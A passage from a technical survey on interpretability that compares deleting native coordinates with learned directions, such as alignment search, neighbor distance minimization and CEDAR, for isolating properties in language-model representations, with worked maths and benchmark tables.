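removes it. They applied this to BERT's final layer and had the model fill in a missing word in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Removing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but hardly affected its choice of verb form. Removing the verb subspace did the reverse. BERT could still tell that a noun or a verb belonged in the gap.

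This is the two-way separation that deleting coordinates in BERT failed to show. The experiment used only 39 basic sentences, each in four versions, and didn't test whether a new probe could still recover the distinctions from other directions. Even so, removing under 1% of the dimensions had a selective effect.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*Ravel* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that compares coordinates and directions under the same conditions. It covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. The aim is to change one of an entity's attributes inside a language model without changing the others.

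Take the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The model processes it, but at the last token of "Paris" the experimenter replaces part of the residual vector with the same part of a vector for Tokyo. If $h_b$ is the vector for Paris and $h_s$ the one for Tokyo, the new vector is

$$h' = P\,h_s + (I - P)\,h_b,$$

where $P$ projects onto the part to swap. If that part holds the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *Cause* score is the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the *Iso* score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. Their average is the *Disentangle* score.

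The earlier two-dimensional example shows why the axes matter. It stores continent $a$ and language $b$ as $\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)$, so Paris ($a = b = 1$) is $(0, \sqrt2)$ and Tokyo ($a = b = -1$) is $(0, -\sqrt2)$. Swapping coordinate 1 between them changes nothing, and swapping coordinate 2 changes both attributes. But swapping only the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ moves Paris to $(-\sqrt2, 0)$, where $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, so the continent changes to Asia and the language stays French.

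*Differential binary masking* chooses coordinates, so its $P$ has the same form as the $M$ used for deletion. *Distributed alignment search* learns $k$ perpendicular unit vectors in any orientation. If these vectors are the rows of $A$, then $P = A^{\top}A$. Both methods are trained on the answers the model should give after a swap. In a "multi-task" version of each, training also penalises changes to the other attributes. The table gives Disentangle scores for Llama 2 7B, first on held-out entities and then on held-out prompts.

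| Method | What it selects | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | Coordinates | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Alignment search | Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task alignment search | Learned directions | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| PCA | Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |

A method that changed nothing would score about 50 (0 for Cause and 100 for Iso), and the coordinate masks barely improve on that. Learned directions score 4 to 12 points higher than the masks with the same kind of supervision. Every coordinate mask is also a projection that alignment search could learn, so alignment search should do at least as well as the masks on its training data. Its advantage on new entities and prompts is therefore more informative.

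No method that Huang and colleagues tried separated every pair of attributes. All five supervised methods left country entangled with language, and latitude with longitude, although language and continent could be separated. A change of axes can't separate two attributes that the model stores together. The best scores came only at layer 16 of the model, so a test on an early layer could make attributes look more entangled than they later become.

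### Later comparisons

Learned directions have mostly kept their lead. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second neural network to choose both the subspace and the token at which to swap, and set a new best result on RAVEL with Llama 3 8B. *SAEBench* (2025) reports a score of 0.87 for a combination of learned directions and a mask. That score isn't comparable with the ones above, because it covers only six attributes of cities and Nobel laureates.

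*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of swap to multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. Its targets included the position of the correct option in a science question and whether an addition carries a one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) added a method that learns directions from the model's own answer probabilities, so it needs no correct answers as training targets. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer, averaged over layers.

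| Target and model | Coordinates | Autoencoder features | Alignment search | Muratore and Mathis | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, Gemma 2 2B | 63 | 54 | 76 | 71 | 33 |
| Option position, Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 55 | 74 | 80 | 33 |
| Carried one, Gemma 2 2B | 33 | 32 | 31 | 38 | 26 |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 38 | 54 | 52 | 26 |

Coordinates are a respectable baseline, beating sparse autoencoder features in every row and alignment search in one. As in the output-language experiments, though, a trained mask that can select hundreds of coordinates will capture much of almost any direction. None of these comparisons includes a mask trained on randomly rotated axes, so they rank coordinates below fitted directions but don't show whether native coordinates are better than arbitrary ones. On RAVEL, the newest method does worse than alignment search but beats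 the other published methods in all but one case.

Using nonlinear maps instead of linear directions can raise scores further. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that used nonlinear maps improved substantially on the earlier baselines. But Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because a nonlinear map's success is weaker evidence about how the model itself stores a variable.

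### Separate without following the axes

One way to check whether a model separates properties, without fitting directions to labels, is to train it on data with a known structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on artificial data whose hidden structure they knew exactly. Five independent random processes each produced a symbol at every step, and a fixed code combined the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. The model received only these tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one had five parts.

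To predict the next token, a model must track what the past reveals about each process. Three numbers describe each process's current state, but the third follows from the other two, so each process needs two dimensions. A model that tracked every combination of the five together would need

$$3^5 - 1 = 242$$

dimensions, while one that tracked them separately would need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. The joint code would always be sufficient, but the separate one is just as accurate when the processes are independent.

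The trained model came very close to the separate code. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its residual stream, compared with a predicted 10 for the separate code and 135 for the joint one. A model with 480 coordinates, enough for the joint code, gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly perpendicular. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the dimensions needed for each added up to 14, compared with 12 for all five together. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were perfectly separate.

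The models initially represented the five processes separately even when this made predictions less accurate. When random noise replaced some tokens, the evidence about the processes became correlated, so representing them separately lost some information. The models still compressed their representations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded them to recover the lost accuracy. This supports the first half of Kuznetsov and colleagues' hypothesis, that training tends to disentangle properties, though only for small models and synthetic data.

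It doesn't support the second half. Shai and colleagues found the subspaces with PCA and didn't test whether they followed the coordinates, and their theory would hold equally well under any rotation. Suppose the ten dimensions lie at an arbitrary angle to the 120 coordinates of the main model. Any ten coordinates would then normally be enough to reconstruct all ten dimensions, by solving ten linear equations in ten unknowns. Without noise, deleting 110 coordinates would remove none of the five processes, and deleting one more would damage a mixture of all of them. Projecting out the right two dimensions would remove exactly one process. Coordinate removal would therefore fail to separate the processes even though the model had perfectly disentangled them.

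### Finding better axes without labels

Two recent methods search for such axes after training, without a predefined list of properties. Both learn a rotation of the whole space, which loses no information unless axes are then removed.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the observation that many features exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "under". They argue that a model should store mutually exclusive features in the same subspace, where overlap does little harm, and independent groups in perpendicular subspaces. Their method, *neighbor distance minimization*, rotates the vectors, divides the new coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation $R$ to minimise

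$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \neq n}\,\bigl\|(Rh_n)^{(s)} - (Rh_m)^{(s)}\bigr\|,$$

where $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is block $s$ of the rotated vector for token $n$. In words, it makes each point's nearest neighbour within each block as close as possible. Blocks that still share a lot of information are merged during training.

The properties $a$ and $b$ show why this can work. When $a$ and $b$ each have their own axis, the values on each axis cluster at $-1$ and $1$. After the 45-degree rotation, they cluster at $-\sqrt2$, 0 and $\sqrt2$. With a little noise, equally wide in every direction, the same number of points is spread over three clusters instead of two, so neighbours are on average about 1.5 times as far apart. Minimising this distance therefore recovers the axes that separate $a$ from $b$.

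Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information whose roles in the model were already known, such as the previous token or the final digits of a year. They swapped one block at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effects were distributed across blocks. The coefficient is 0 if every block matters equally and close to 1 if a single block accounts for nearly all of the effect.

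| Axes | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Native coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| PCA, better of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Clusters of autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |

This comparison finally includes a random rotation, and the native coordinates do no better than it. But the test is unfair to them in one respect, because their blocks were runs of consecutive coordinates, with the same sizes as the learned blocks. A property confined to coordinates 3, 300 and 700 would have been split between blocks and looked spread out. Grouping the native coordinates by how much information they share would have been fairer. The learned result is also somewhat overstated, since it comes from the settings that did best on these tests.

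The learned blocks often had a recognisable role. In one layer of GPT-2, separate blocks held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one block of 256 dimensions mattered for recalling a stored fact, and another of 64 for copying a conflicting claim from the prompt. Some small blocks had no clear interpretation. The search began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it couldn't isolate a property that takes up only one or two.

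*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) develops CEDAR, a method for models that connect images with text, which aims for single coordinates instead. CEDAR subtracts the average embedding, rotates the result, keeps only the $k$ largest coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to bring the output as close as possible to the original embedding, starting with all coordinates and gradually reducing $k$ to about 10. The output can stay close only if the rotation concentrates each embedding in a few coordinates, which can differ from one image to the next.

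CEDAR captured 75% of the variance in embeddings from the image model CLIP with an average of 11.5 of the 768 coordinates. If the axes were randomly oriented, the 11 or 12 largest entries of an embedding would hold only about 12% of its squared length. In a small study, 21 people rated captions that a language model wrote from the compressed embeddings. Most captions failed to describe the image when the compression used the native axes, but ratings came close to those for the full embedding when it used CEDAR's axes.

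This is a large practical gain over the native axes, but axes that compress embeddings well don't necessarily have a clear meaning. Kubaty and colleagues label each new axis with the word whose text embedding is closest to it, and since every direction has a closest word, a label alone doesn't show that the axis has that meaning. The axis labelled "lure" did respond most strongly to pictures of fish, anglers and tackle, and people preferred CEDAR's labels to those of a sparse autoencoder, which is better evidence. They didn't label the native axes for comparison. Sparse autoencoders also needed fewer active features than CEDAR for the same accuracy (4.2 in the best case, against 11.5), although they had eight times as many features available.

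### Reserving coordinates in advance

Developers can avoid the search by choosing a property's coordinates before training. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) describes a six-layer encoder that reserves 48 of its 768 coordinates for a token's position in the text and 720 for its meaning. The two groups have separate normalisation and separate matrices in the attention layers. The model combines them only when it computes attention weights and inside the MLP blocks, which write their results back to each group separately. It predicts words using only the 720 meaning coordinates.

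The architecture therefore gives the boundary between the two blocks a fixed meaning, which Adam's indirect influence can't be relied on to provide. Rotating the whole residual stream would mix the blocks and break the model. Within a block, the axes can still be rotated freely, as in Matryoshka training. The model put 94% of the variance of its position vectors into two of 48 dimensions, but those two need not align with particular coordinates.

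Even this design didn't separate position completely. Lequeu and colleagues trained linear probes on each block to predict a token's position in the text, and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that a probe explains.

| Layer | Position from the 48 | Position from the 720 | Place within sentence, from the 48 | Place within sentence, from the 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
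| Third | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Fifth | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Deleting the 48 coordinates reserved for position would leave a quarter or more of the variation in position recoverable in these layers. The token's place within its sentence would remain almost as recoverable as before, because it is encoded in the coordinates meant for meaning. If so much information about position remains in an architecture built to separate position from meaning, we shouldn't expect deletion to remove a property cleanly from a model like BERT, which has no such separation.

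The separation did little harm to performance. The model scored 0.78 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 0.79 for the best conventional version, and it matched or slightly exceeded the best conventional version on SQuAD. It also did best on 42 of 65 linguistic probes, though it had about 6% more parameters than most of the models it was compared with. These are small encoders, and a developer would have to choose the reserved properties before training.

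### What learned directions cost

Deleting coordinates from an existing model requires only a list of positions, whereas a full rotation of 768 coordinates has $768 \cdot 767 / 2 = 294{,}528$ free parameters, and even a 10-dimensional subspace has 7,580. These extra parameters let learned directions find properties that coordinates miss, but also let them fit chance patterns in the training data. In RAVEL, the directions that alignment search found in early layers often failed on entities outside its training data. Arbitrary labels can occasionally require few dimensions too. In the third task that Hernandez and Andreas tried, finding the word on which another word depends, the version with arbitrary labels needed fewer dimensions of BERT than the real one in every layer.

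A powerful enough swapping method may also add new information to the model instead of revealing what was already there. *HyperDAS* discusses this risk, and Muratore and Mathis add that a subspace can change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the variable it supposedly represents. Their own results also depended heavily on the training labels. They swapped answers between science questions, using source questions that the model had got wrong. Directions trained on the model's own answer probabilities transferred its wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers.

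With little data, the main obstacle may simply be estimating the direction accurately. Suppose a yes/no property shifts the average embedding by 2 units in some direction, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each of 768 coordinates. The best linear probe is then right 84% of the time. With 100 labelled texts of each kind, the difference between the two averages is a poor estimate of the true direction, because the small errors on each coordinate add up to about 3.9 units. Removing the estimated direction lowers the best possible accuracy only to 81%. Removing a direction estimated from 10,000 texts of each kind lowers it to about 58%. If the whole shift were on one coordinate, 100 texts of each kind would be enough to identify that coordinate, and deleting it would reduce accuracy to 50%.
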